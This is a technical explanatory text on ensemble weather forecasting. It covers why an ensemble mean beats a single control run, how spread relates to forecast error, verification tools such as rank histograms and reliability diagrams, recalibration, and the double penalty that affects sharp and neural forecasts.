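### Early in a forecast

At the start of the forecast, the control run's only error is the analysis error, which has variance $a$. Suppose the perturbations also have variance $a$, as they should, and are independent of the analysis error. Each perturbed member then contains both the analysis error and its own perturbation, so its error variance is $2a$. Averaging $M$ perturbed members leaves the analysis error but mostly cancels the perturbations, so the error variance of the mean is $a(1+1/M)$.

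While growth is linear, the tangent-linear operator $L$ acts on the average of several perturbations exactly as it acts on each one, so

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L d_i = L\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d_i\right)$$

If the perturbations average to zero at the start, they still average to zero later, and the mean coincides with the control run. Pairing each perturbation with its negative guarantees a zero average. With independent perturbations, the mean has a higher error variance than the control run, by 10% for 10 members and 2% for 50. In the table, $g$ is the factor by which errors have grown.

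| Forecast | Error variance at the start | During linear growth | After saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control run | $a$ | $g^2a$ | $2v$ |
| One perturbed member | $2a$ | $2g^2a$ | $2v$ |
| Mean of $M$ perturbed members | $a(1+1/M)$ | $g^2a(1+1/M)$ | $v(1+1/M)$ |

A perturbed member and the truth are separate draws from the same distribution, so the member has twice the error variance of the best available forecast, both at the start and after errors saturate. The control run starts at the centre of that distribution but ends up as another draw from it, while the ensemble mean stays near the centre throughout.

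These results assume that all the members are perturbations of one analysis. The average of $M$ analyses with independent errors would start with an error variance of only $a/M$. Analyses from different weather centres come closest to this independence, although the centres share many observations. Toth and colleagues cite tests in which the mean of six forecasts from different centres beat the mean of ECMWF's 50 members, and ask whether the different starting states or the different models were responsible.

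### How often a perturbed member beats the control run

For a single quantity, a perturbed member starts closer to the truth than the control run only if its perturbation points towards the truth and is less than twice the control run's error. In the ECMWF paper *Ensemble prediction*, Palmer, Buizza and colleagues calculate that this happens 35% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. The share falls to 28% for two independent quantities taken together, 7% for ten, and about one in a million for a hundred.

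In *Ensemble forecasting*, Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in 180 forecasts from the 20-member US global ensemble in the winter of 2017–18. They measured errors in the 500 hPa height over the whole belt from 30° to 65° north. At short lead times, the error variance of the perturbed members was about double that of the control run. Until day 3.5, even the most accurate member was on average worse than the control run. When they treated one member as the truth, which made the model and the perturbations perfect by construction, this remained true until day 5.

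They attribute this to the number of independent ways the forecasts can be wrong, which they estimate at about 33 for this field at the start. In 33 dimensions, a random perturbation lies almost at right angles to the actual error. Only about 1/33 of its squared size falls along the error, and the rest is new error.

Palmer and colleagues point out that a perturbed member will usually predict some weather systems better than the control run and others worse, so it can easily be the better forecast for southern England while being worse for the hemisphere. ECMWF could make every member more accurate by shrinking the perturbations. But when it tried this in 29 cases from 2005, the ensemble's probability forecasts became worse because the members stayed too close to the control run.

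### Curvature separates the mean from the control run

Let $f$ be the function that turns an initial value into a forecast, and let $d$ be a perturbation that averages to zero. For small perturbations,

$$f(x+d) \approx f(x) + f'(x)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(x)\,d^2$$

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, which leaves

$$E[f(x+d)] \approx f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(x)\,\mathrm{var}(d)$$

The mean therefore differs from the control run only if $f$ is curved. With several variables, the difference also depends on the covariances of the perturbations, similar to the term that Epstein found missing from a forecast started from the mean state.

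If the forecast is $f(x) = x^2$ and the control run starts at $x = 1$, the control forecast is 1. Perturbations of ±0.1 give forecasts of 1.21 and 0.81, which average 1.01. Perturbations of ±0.5 give 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25, so a perturbation five times as large moves the mean 25 times as far from the control forecast.

The shift helps if the perturbations match the real uncertainty. Suppose the true starting value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so the outcome will be 0.25 or 2.25. The control run's forecast of 1 misses by 0.75 or 1.25, for an average squared error of 1.0625. The mean's forecast of 1.25 misses by 1 either way, so its squared error is 1. The error falls by 0.0625, or about 6%, which is the square of the 0.25 shift and follows from the theorem on squared error. If the true starting value is instead 0.9 or 1.1 and the perturbations are ±0.1, the error falls by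 only 0.25%.

The shift makes the forecast worse if the perturbations are much too large. If the true starting value is 0.9 or 1.1 but the perturbations are ±0.5, the ensemble mean is still 1.25. Its average squared error is 0.098, more than twice the control run's 0.040.

In the atmosphere, saturation is an important source of curvature. Toth and Kalnay (1995), in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method*, describe a travelling low whose position or depth is slightly wrong in the analysis. The error follows the saturating growth equation that Lorenz used in 1982. Suppose the initial error is 0.10, on a scale where saturation is 1, and a pair of perturbations changes it to 0.15 and 0.05. By the time the control run's error reaches 0.50, the larger error has grown to 0.61 and the smaller one to 0.32. They average 0.47, so the mean's error is about 6% smaller than the control run's.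 This happens because the larger error grows more slowly as it approaches saturation.

This example assumes that the perturbations lie along the actual error. Toth and Kalnay add that a growing perturbation at right angles to that error makes the mean worse, because the control run has no error in the perturbation's direction and the paired runs no longer cancel exactly once growth is nonlinear. A forecaster doesn't know the direction of the actual error, so any real set of perturbations contains some along it and some at right angles to it.

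### When the mean overtakes the control run

If growth is still linear, two runs started from equal and opposite perturbations should depart from the control run by equal and opposite amounts, which makes such pairs a simple test of linearity. Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001) point out in *Linear Regime Duration* that several methods of choosing perturbations assume linear growth without testing it.

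Feng and colleagues found that the mean and the control run of the US ensemble were almost identical for the first day. Between days one and two, averaging removed little of the unpredictable part of the forecast and lost some of the predictable part. The mean became more accurate than the control run from roughly day two for the 500 hPa height. Palmer and colleagues found that the mean and the control run of ECMWF's ensemble were essentially equal for the first couple of days. ECMWF's separate single forecast, HRES, ran at a higher resolution at the time and was more accurate than the ensemble mean for the first few days.

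The crossover comes sooner for quantities with a lot of small-scale detail, because small-scale errors saturate sooner. Palmer and colleagues reported that the ECMWF mean for precipitation was about as accurate as the higher-resolution forecast from the start and more accurate later. For severe thunderstorms in a regional model, *Ensemble Mean Storm-Scale Performance in the Presence of Nonlinearity* reports that the mean and a run started from the mean initial state differed significantly within six hours, which it describes as a warning that the mean is becoming unrealistic. The nonlinear growth that makes a lower squared error possible also makes the mean less like an actual storm.

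ECMWF's user guide measures skill at longer lead times by the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation across a map between the predicted and observed departures from normal. Below 0.6, it considers a forecast no longer useful for placing large weather systems. The control run typically falls to 0.6 on day eight or nine, and the ensemble mean on about day ten. In the year to June 2024, the mean's correlation for the 500 hPa height on day nine matched that of a single perturbed member on day seven. The mean has a larger advantage over a perturbed member than over the control run because the control run is the better forecast of the two. In the winter of 2016–17, the control run was almost a day ahead of a perturbed member by day ten, according to ECMWF.

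### Filtering noise or correcting the initial error

The mean's advantage may come from correcting part of the error in the day's initial conditions, as in the example of the travelling low, or simply from removing features that the model can no longer predict.

A single wave shows how the removal works. Suppose the members agree on the size and shape of a wave but disagree about its position, with a normally distributed phase error of standard deviation $\sigma$. Their average is

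$$E[\cos(kx+\phi)] = e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos(kx)$$

If a wave's position varies by 500 km among the members, a wave 4,000 km long keeps 73% of its height in the ensemble mean, while one 1,000 km long keeps less than 1%. Averaging therefore removes the less predictable scales, and it removes more on days and in regions where the members disagree more. A fixed smoothing of the control run cannot adjust in this way.

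Part of the benefit is nevertheless available from a single run, by shrinking its departures from normal. Consider a perfect ensemble in which the departures in each member and in the outcome have variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The error variances are then

$$\text{one member: } 2v(1-\rho), \qquad \text{shrunk by the factor } \rho\text{: } v(1-\rho^2), \qquad \text{mean of many: } v(1-\rho)$$

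When nothing is predictable and $\rho = 0$, the shrunk member and the mean both have an error variance of $v$, so shrinking a single member achieves the whole late-range gain without an ensemble. With $\rho = 0.6$, the error variance is $0.8v$ for the raw member, $0.64v$ for the shrunk member and $0.4v$ for the mean. Averaging does better here because shrinking also weakens the predictable part of the forecast, which averaging preserves.

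Toth and Kalnay favoured the explanation that averaging corrects initial errors. In their test, the mean of 10 bred members beat both a control run smoothed as well as possible and ensembles with random perturbations. They report improvements of 0.04 to 0.11 in anomaly correlation from day seven onwards.

Toth's later work suggests instead that the mean gains mostly by removing saturated features, those whose forecast errors have stopped growing. The 2017 slides describe the earlier smoothing comparison as a small study. They estimate that perturbations account for only about 1% of the variance of the actual error at the start and 25% after two weeks. In a simplified model of error growth, even perturbations of ideal size and direction lowered the mean's error by only about 8%, compared with up to 29% from removing saturated features. That removal also explained almost all the error reduction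 in a 14-member US ensemble. These results agree with the theory for long lead times and with the timing of the mean's gain, which is small until the smaller scales begin to saturate.

Feng and colleagues go much further, concluding that any rational user would gain more from the control run, with its uncertainty estimated from past errors, than from an ensemble. They split each forecast's departure from normal into a part along the observed departure, called Information, and a part at right angles to it, called Noise. The ensemble mean had much less Noise than the control run, but only as much Information as a control forecast with about 18 hours more lead time.

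That conclusion depends on the measure. The mean's component along the observed departure is the average of the members' components. If the members have less Information than the control run, the mean will normally have less too, however much Noise the averaging removes. The measure also falls when a forecast is merely scaled down, and a mean always has a smaller amplitude than its members. Anomaly correlation does not depend on amplitude, and the mean scores better on it in ECMWF's figures. In the perfect ensemble above, members that correlate with the outcome at 0.36 have a mean that correlates at $\sqrt{0.36}$, or 0.6. The 18-hour loss shows that averaging weakens some features the control run had right, but not that the control run is the better single estimate.

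### What the mean leaves out

Because the mean contains only what the members agree on, it has to vary less than the weather does. For a perfect ensemble with many members,

$$v = \mathrm{Var}(\text{ensemble mean}) + E[\text{spread}^2]$$

so every increase in the average squared spread reduces the variance of the mean by the same amount. Brenowitz and colleagues describe the average of several forecasts of a simple chaotic system as "too smooth and unlike the truth". Networks trained to minimise squared error tend towards the same smoothness, even when they produce a single forecast.

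ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting*, part of its user guide, lists the main ways a smooth mean can mislead users. The mean is not a consistent state of the atmosphere. Its pressure gradients weaken with lead time, so a forecaster who infers the wind from them will tend to underestimate it. Averages of different variables may also be inconsistent with each other. If a low passes north of a town in one member and south of it in another, the town might have a 20 m/s westerly wind in the first and a 20 m/s easterly in the second. The average wind vector is then zero, although the average wind speed is 20 m/s.

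The ensemble mean is worst at representing extremes. Suppose three of ten members forecast 50 mm of rain for a valley and the other seven forecast none. The mean is 15 mm, which no member predicts, and it shows neither that a dry day is likely nor that there is a 30% chance of a flood. ECMWF recommends using probabilities instead of the mean when the spread is large, particularly for rain and cloud, and suggests plotting the mean together with the spread or the probability of severe weather.

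Averaging also does not remove errors that all members share. If every run has the same bias $b$, then after saturation the mean squared error of one run is $2v + b^2$ and that of the mean is $v(1+1/M) + b^2$. With $M = 50$ members and a climatological standard deviation of $\sqrt{v} = 3$°C, averaging unbiased runs cuts the root-mean-square error from 4.2 to 3.0°C, or 29%. If all the runs are 3°C too warm, it cuts the error from 5.2 to 4.3°C, or only 18%. A centre can estimate a steady bias from past forecasts and subtract it from either a single run or the mean.

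The ensemble mean can fall where no outcome is likely. Suppose a cold front is equally likely to reach a city by noon, with a temperature near 8°C, or to stall and leave it near 18°C, with a standard deviation of about 1°C around each value. The mean of a large perfect ensemble is 13°C. Its mean squared error is 26, half the 52 of a randomly chosen member, because a member that has the wrong outcome is off by about 10°C. But a random member is within 2°C of the actual temperature about 42% of the time, while the mean almost never is.

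Which forecast is better depends on what the user loses by being wrong. Someone whose losses grow with the square of the error is better off with the average, 13°C, but someone who has to choose between preparing for 8°C and preparing for 18°C needs to know that both are possible. The same problem arises when a storm's possible tracks split into two groups, because the average position may lie on a path that no member takes.

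## What the spread of an ensemble says about forecast uncertainty

The ensemble in the cold-front example has a spread of about 5°C, which at least indicates that its mean of 13°C could be well off. The spread is useful in this way only if forecasts with a spread of 5°C do miss by about that much. Checking this takes many forecasts, as does checking the accuracy of the mean.

### The truth as one more member

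An ensemble is statistically consistent if the truth behaves like one more member. If someone shuffled the true temperature in with the forecast temperatures each day, no statistical test could pick it out more often than chance. *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) uses the statistical term exchangeability for this property, which means that reordering the truth and the members doesn't change their joint probabilities.

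This condition determines how large the error of the ensemble mean should be. On a given day, let the $M$ members $x_i$ and the truth $y$ be independent draws from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of variances that gave the error of the ensemble mean $\bar{x}$ after saturation then applies at any lead time:

$$E\big[(\bar{x}-y)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \sigma^2 = \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2$$

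A forecaster doesn't know $\sigma^2$ and has to estimate it from the members:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$ corrects for the members lying closer to their own average than to $\mu$, so $s^2$ equals $\sigma^2$ on average. Over many days, each with its own $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should therefore equal $(1+1/M)$ times the average of $s^2$. Leutbecher derives this relation for independent draws in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, a 2009 ECMWF seminar paper. Dirkson and Buehner credit Fortin and colleagues with a 2014 proof that exchangeability is enough.

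The mean of a consistent 10-member ensemble with a spread of 2.0°C (the square root of the average $s^2$) should have a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt{1.1}\times 2.0$, or 2.1°C. If the actual error is 3.0°C, the corrected spread-error ratio is 2.1/3.0, or 0.70, and the ensemble is underdispersive. The correction adds 5% to the spread for 10 members and 1% for 50, or 11% and 2% if $s^2$ is calculated with the divisor $M$ instead of $M-1$. Leutbecher advises applying the correction whenever an ensemble has 20 members or fewer.

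The same relation holds for the position of a storm. The variance is then the sum of the east–west and north–south variances, and the error is the distance between the mean position and the actual one.

### Spread and the error of a single day

Even in a consistent ensemble, the spread gives only the width of the distribution that the day's error is drawn from. For example, a perfect ensemble might have normally distributed errors and a spread of 1°C on half of all days and 3°C on the other half.

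| Spread | Average absolute error | Days with an error below 1°C | Days with an error above 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.8°C | 68% | 0.3% |
| 3°C | 2.4°C | 26% | 32% |

Errors above 3°C are more than 100 times as common on the high-spread days, so the spread is useful to anyone who has to guard against them. But the error is still within 1°C on about a quarter of those days. A randomly chosen low-spread day has a larger error than a randomly chosen high-spread day about one time in five. Across all days, the correlation between the spread and the absolute error is only 0.51, even though nothing is wrong with the ensemble.

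To see where this number comes from, write the error as $\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal random number that the ensemble cannot predict. The average of $|Z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the correlation between $\sigma$ and $|\sigma Z|$ works out as

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\frac{1-g}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}g}}, \qquad g = \frac{(E[\sigma])^2}{E[\sigma^2]}$$

Hopson, Weiss and Webster, in *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, identify $g$ as the ratio that determines the correlation. If the spread is the same every day, $g$ is 1 and the correlation is zero, because a constant cannot correlate with anything. As the spread varies more from day to day, $g$ approaches 0 and the correlation approaches its upper limit of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. In the example $g$ is 4/5. For the distance error of a storm's position, with equal uncertainty in both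 directions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.89.

Real ensembles stay well below the bound. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, put the typical day-to-day standard deviation of the logarithm of the spread at 0.3 to 0.5. If the spread follows a log-normal distribution, as in their model, the formula gives a correlation of 0.36 to 0.53 for a perfect large ensemble. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, studied the US global ensemble and found that the strength of the relationship varied by region, along with the day-to-day variability of the spread. They also argue that spread is most informative when it is unusually large or small for the place. In NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*, scientists ran a simplified atmospheric model over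 21 winters and found that the three-day spread varied most over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic, where slow changes in the large-scale circulation alter the jet stream.

A low correlation between spread and error is therefore weak evidence against an ensemble. It is better to compare the correlation with the one the same ensemble would have if it were perfect, which can be estimated by treating a randomly chosen member as the truth. For ECMWF rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra catchment, one to ten days ahead, Hopson and colleagues found correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 using the observed errors and 0.49 to 0.68 using a member as the truth. So the spread carried some information about the error, but less than it would have in a perfect ensemble.

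Grouping forecasts by their spread makes the relationship between spread and error easier to see. Roulston (2005), in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, used a year of ECMWF forecasts of the 500 hPa height over North America. At four days, the absolute error of the control run had a correlation of 0.43 with the spread, 0.27 with the average error at the same place over the previous 30 forecasts, and 0.25 with the steepness of the predicted field. When he sorted the forecasts by spread and averaged the errors in blocks of 1,000, the average error rose almost in a straight line with the spread.

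### How much the daily variation in spread is worth

A centre could instead ignore the day's spread and give every forecast the same error distribution, estimated from past forecasts. Leutbecher tested this on ECMWF forecasts of the north–south wind about 1.5 km up, in the northern mid-latitudes in winter 2008–09. He scored the forecasts with the CRPS, which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome, and converted the differences in score into hours of lead time.

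At day five, the ensemble was 21 hours better than the control run with a fixed error distribution, but only 4 hours better than the ensemble mean with one. Most of its advantage over the control run thus came from a better central forecast, and little from predicting which days were uncertain. With a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasts that gave a very low probability to what happened, the gain over the ensemble mean with fixed errors was 11 hours. By the same score there was no gain at day two, which Leutbecher attributes to poor initial perturbations. The fixed distributions were based on errors from a smaller set of older forecasts, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Even so, a gap of 21 hours is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' preference for a control run with such an error estimate.

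### Reliability and sharpness

A forecast system is reliable if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on 40% of the days with a forecast 40% chance of rain. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. A single forecast without an error estimate is perfectly sharp because it puts all the probability on one value.

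In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly reliable but almost useless. Suppose a colleague gives 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, which also averages 30%. If it rains on 90% of the days in the first group and 10% in the second, the colleague's forecasts are just as reliable and much sharper. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters aim for the sharpest distributions that are still reliable.

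An ensemble made of random days from past Januaries has a spread-error ratio of 1, because the truth is indistinguishable from its members when all January days are considered together. Yet it contains no information about the coming week. The size of the error therefore matters as well as its agreement with the spread. In Leutbecher's comparison of four global ensembles in the winter of 2008–09, the Canadian ensemble had the most realistic variation in spread at one and two days but also the largest errors in its mean, and ECMWF's ensemble gave better probability forecasts overall.

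### Rank histograms

The spread-error ratio uses only variances, while a rank histogram tests more of the distribution. The histogram counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the members, sorted from lowest to highest. The five forecasts for the city were 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20°C, which leave six slots: below 14, the four gaps between neighbours, and above 20. An outcome of 18.5°C goes into the fifth slot. In a consistent ensemble the outcome is equally likely to land in any of the $M+1$ slots, so over many days the histogram should be flat.

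The truth should therefore fall outside the ensemble on 18% of days (2 in 11) with 10 members and on 4% of days with 50. In the ensemble above, with a spread of 2.0°C and an error of 3.0°C, the truth would fall outside on about 33% of days if both distributions were normal and centred on the same value. Too little spread overfills the end slots and makes the histogram U-shaped, while too much makes it dome-shaped. If the members are too cold on average, the outcomes pile up in the high slots and the histogram slopes.

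These shapes can have other causes. Hamill showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a U shape can come from members that are too warm in some weather situations and too cold in others, even if their spread is right. Errors in the observations also push outcomes into the end slots. Bumps in the histogram may also be due to chance, because neighbouring places and successive days have similar weather, so 1,000 cases may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones.

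A flat histogram can also be misleading. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts by a forecaster who, at random, set the centre of the distribution too high, set it too low, or centred it correctly but made its variance 69% too large. Every forecast was wrong, but the errors offset each other, and the version of the histogram used for continuous distributions looked flat.

The histogram also covers only one quantity at a time. Suppose the temperature forecasts for two towns each have a correct spread of 2°C. If the real errors in the two towns have a correlation of 0.9, the average of the two temperatures has an uncertainty of 1.9°C, but an ensemble that treats the errors as independent gives 1.4°C. The histogram for the average would then be U-shaped even though the histogram for each town is flat. This matters for forecasts of anything that depends on a whole region, such as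 a river flood or electricity demand.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram checks the forecast probabilities of an event, such as more than 10 mm of rain. It groups forecasts by probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against that probability. A point lies on the diagonal if the event happened as often as forecast, and below it if the event happened less often. A curve flatter than the diagonal means the forecasts were overconfident, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low.

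Small ensembles produce that flat curve even when they are consistent. Suppose the lead time is so long that nothing is predictable, and the event has a 30% chance every day. The share of 10 members that predict it will vary randomly, mostly between 10% and 50%. The event still happens 30% of the time whatever that share is, so the curve is a horizontal line. The members are drawn from the right distribution, and the error comes only from treating the share of 10 members as the probability. Dirkson and Buehner note that this effect is largest when predictability is low.

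A diagram for one event can also fail to show faults that affect forecasts of another. In one simulation, the ensemble members departed far too strongly from normal. This fault did not affect how reliably the ensemble predicted above-median temperatures, because enlarging a departure doesn't change its sign. But it made the ensemble greatly exaggerate the chance of extreme heat.

### When the ratio misleads

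An overall spread-error ratio of 1 can hide regional errors in the spread that cancel. Suppose the spread of a large ensemble is 1°C in one region where the error is 3°C, and 3°C in another region of equal size where the error is 1°C. The average squared spread and the average squared error are both 5, so the overall ratio is 1, even though the spread is much too small in the first region and much too large in the second.

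Too much spread on some days can likewise cancel too little on others. Leutbecher sorted forecasts into 20 groups by spread and found that, one and two days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble had too much spread in the high-spread groups and too little in the low-spread ones. An earlier study of the same ensemble had found a nearly ideal relationship between spread and error by day five.

Bias can look like too little spread. In the 10-member example, the squared error is 9.0 and the spread accounts for 4.4 of it. If every member were about 2.1°C too warm, the squared bias would account for the remaining 4.6. The spread would then be right, and subtracting 2.1°C from each member would correct the bias.

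Observation error has a similar effect. If the thermometer has a typical error of 1°C, its error variance of 1.0 must be subtracted from the 9.0 before the comparison, which raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.74. Using the analysis as the truth avoids instrument error at single stations, but the forecast and the later analysis come from the same system and can share errors. This makes the forecast look more accurate than it is, mainly in the first day or two.

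Dirkson and Buehner combine these effects in a single equation. Let $b$ be the average bias, $v_x$ and $v_y$ the variances of a member and of the truth over the whole season, $C_{xx}$ the covariance between two members, and $C_{xy}$ the covariance between a member and the truth. Then

$$E\Big[\left(1+\tfrac{1}{M}\right)s^2-(\bar{x}-y)^2\Big] = -b^2 + (v_x-v_y) - 2\,(C_{xx}-C_{xy})$$

In a consistent ensemble, $b$ and both differences are zero. The spread matches the error whenever the right-hand side sums to zero, which can also happen when nonzero terms cancel.

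A mismatch can even suggest the opposite of the real problem. In one of their cases, the 50 members' departures from normal are twice as large as real ones, but the members correlate with the truth at 0.9, the same as with each other. The figures below assume that real temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 5°C.

| Version of the ensemble | Spread | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
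| Original | 3.2°C | 5.0°C |
| Random noise added to each member | 5.0°C | 5.0°C |
| Each member's departure from normal halved | 1.6°C | 1.6°C |

The original ensemble looks underdispersive, and its rank histogram is U-shaped. Adding noise corrects both diagnostics but does not improve the ensemble mean. Halving the departures also makes the spread match the error, by halving the spread and reducing the error to a third of its original value. A centre that simply increases the spread whenever it is smaller than the error may therefore make its forecasts worse.

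Dirkson and Buehner found a related fault in the Canadian ensemble, using two summer months of five-day temperature forecasts. Each member's temperature varied too much from day to day in the southeastern United States. After they accounted for the average bias, the spread still matched the error because the covariance term cancelled the excess, but the ensemble predicted extreme heat too often. They recommend checking the bias, the variance and the correlations separately.

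### Why ensembles are underdispersive

Many mismatches between an ensemble's spread and its forecast error do reflect a real problem with the spread. Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026) write in *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* that operational systems are still frequently underdispersive, meaning that their spread is too small relative to their forecast error.

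Early in a forecast, an ensemble can have too little spread because the initial perturbations are too small or decay at first, because differences between forecasts grow too slowly in the model, or because the ensemble leaves out model error. Late in a forecast, the initial perturbations hardly matter, and the spread depends on how much the model's weather varies. A model with too few strong storms will then have too little spread, whatever the initial perturbations.

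Kühbacher and colleagues separated some of these causes in a toy atmosphere with eight large-scale variables, each coupled to 32 small, fast ones. The forecast model contained only the large-scale variables and a formula for the effect of the rest. They made 20 perturbed starts from each of 300 true states, and for formulas with a random part they repeated each start 20 times with different random numbers. The perturbations changed how fast the members spread apart but not how far apart they ended up. Random terms that persisted from one step to the next increased the early spread and brought it closer to the forecast error. Varying the formula's coefficients within their statistical uncertainty could not replace these terms, because that uncertainty almost vanishes with plenty of training data, while the small-scale variability it leaves out remains.

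A centre can make up for slow error growth with oversized initial perturbations, but then the spread is too large at the start. Leutbecher's 2009 paper describes this problem in ECMWF's 2002 ensemble, which had too much spread in the first days and too little later. A later revision made the model's physics more active, so errors grew faster. ECMWF could then cut the initial perturbations by 30% and still have the right spread several days ahead. When the paper was written, the ensemble still had too little spread in the tropics.

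### Recalibration and its limits

Centres also correct ensembles statistically after the run, with the help of past forecasts and observations. A simple method moves and rescales the members:

$$x_i^{*} = a + \alpha\,\bar{x} + \beta\,(x_i-\bar{x})$$

The constant $a$ removes a steady bias, $\alpha$ corrects how strongly the mean varies, and $\beta$ widens or narrows the ensemble around that mean. For temperatures measured as departures from normal, the right correction in the table above is $a=0$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, which cannot be found by tuning $\beta$ alone.

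Another common method replaces the members with a normal distribution whose variance is $c + d\,s^2$. The constant $c$ is the uncertainty that is the same every day, and $d$ sets how much weight the day's spread gets. If the 10-member ensemble is unbiased, its $s^2$ averages 4, and the normal distribution around its mean must have an average variance of 9. Several choices of $c$ and $d$ achieve this.

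| Choice | Predicted error when the spread is 1°C | Predicted error when the spread is 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| $c=0$, $d=2.25$ | 1.5°C | 4.5°C |
| $c=5$, $d=1$ | 2.4°C | 3.7°C |
| $c=9$, $d=0$ | 3.0°C | 3.0°C |

All of them have the right uncertainty on average. Finding which comes closest on individual days requires past forecasts. A noisy relationship between spread and error moves the fit towards the bottom row, where the daily spread has no effect.

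*Spread Calibration of Ensemble MOS Forecasts*, by Veenhuis, describes a scheme of this kind at the US National Weather Service. The scheme corrects the temperature forecasts for a station from 42 members of the US and Canadian ensembles, then estimates the likely error from their spread with a regression fitted to that station. Where the regression shows no positive relationship between spread and error, or only a very weak one, the scheme uses a nearly constant error instead. At 335 stations, the forecasts were more reliable than those from an earlier method with one spread adjustment for all stations, and their spread varied more from day to day.

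*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) reports that, for temperatures in the western United States and the flow of the Brahmaputra, statistical recalibration could make an ensemble as reliable as a perfect one but also remove information contained in the changes in its spread.

The method also assumes that the future resembles the training period. After a model upgrade, the old corrections may no longer fit, and a centre needs new forecasts of past dates to re-estimate them. Extreme events are rare in any archive, so the corrections are least certain where users most need them. Recalibration also cannot supply a scenario that the members lack. If the typhoon passes east of an island in every member, widening the ensemble raises the chance of a western track, but it raises the chance of a track much farther east by a similar amount, regardless of which tracks that day's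 winds would allow.

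## Comparing a single forecast with an ensemble fairly

Whether a single run or an ensemble is the better forecast depends partly on the score. Suppose a storm drops 40 mm of rain on district 5 in a row of ten and leaves the others dry. One forecaster predicts the same storm but in district 6. Another spreads the same amount of rain evenly over districts 4 to 7, and a third predicts no rain anywhere.

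| Forecast | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Error in the heaviest rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp storm, one district off | 17.9 mm | 8 mm | 0 mm |
| Blurred storm | 11.0 mm | 6 mm | 30 mm |
| No storm | 12.6 mm | 4 mm | 40 mm |

Each forecast wins on one of the three measures.

### The double penalty

The sharp forecast loses points twice for one mistake, once for the rain missing from district 5 and once for the rain wrongly predicted in district 6. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Lledó illustrates it in *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF* with a forecast that misplaces a feature and has a higher mean absolute error than a forecast with no feature.

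A blurred forecast can still have the lowest expected squared error. If the storm is equally likely to hit any of districts 4 to 7, the best forecast by that measure is the conditional mean, 10 mm in each district, though nobody should plan drainage around that figure.

The same arithmetic applies to a network trained on squared error. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, split the error of a weather map by wavelength. Let $r$ be the forecast's amplitude at one wavelength divided by the true amplitude, and $c$ the correlation between forecast and truth at that wavelength. As a share of the true variance, the squared error is

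$$r^2 + 1 - 2rc$$

which is smallest when $r = c$, just as it paid to shrink a single run's departures from normal. For small features with a correlation of 0.3, full amplitude gives an error of 1.4, while no features at all give only 1. Whenever the correlation is below 0.5, removing the features beats keeping them at full strength.

Subich and colleagues observed this smoothing during the training of GraphCast, a deterministic neural model from Google DeepMind. At wavelengths of about 400 km, the amplitude of its forecasts closely followed their correlation with the truth. In five-day forecasts, the finished model lost a quarter of the energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. After they briefly retrained it with an objective that separates amplitude errors from correlation errors, it kept realistic detail down to about 160 km. Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km five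 days ahead, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. So the smoothing comes from the training objective and is not inherent to neural models.

A physics-based run keeps its storms at full strength even when they are in the wrong place, which raises its root-mean-square error. Comparing it with a smooth neural forecast on that measure therefore favors the neural one. The physics-based ensemble mean is a fairer comparison, since averaging also removes unpredictable features and can by itself cut the error by a factor of up to $\sqrt{2}$. Another option is to smooth each forecast by the amount that minimizes its error. According to Subich and colleagues, GraphCast's developers did this to show that smoothing alone did not explain the model's lead.

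This problem predates neural models. JWGFVR's *Why, when a model resolution is improved*, from an international working group on forecast verification, describes how a finer physics-based model can score worse than a coarse one because it produces sharp small-scale features inside a misplaced cyclone. ECMWF's *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* describes one remedy, which is to compare the forecast and observed shares of rainy grid points within areas of increasing size. A forecast that places a storm one district off is penalized only slightly when the areas are several districts wide.

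### One score for both kinds of forecast

For an outcome $y$, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a forecast distribution is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, and lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between forecast and outcome. The second reduces the score by an amount that grows with the spread of the forecast. A single forecast has no spread, so $X$ and $X'$ are always equal and the CRPS becomes the absolute error.

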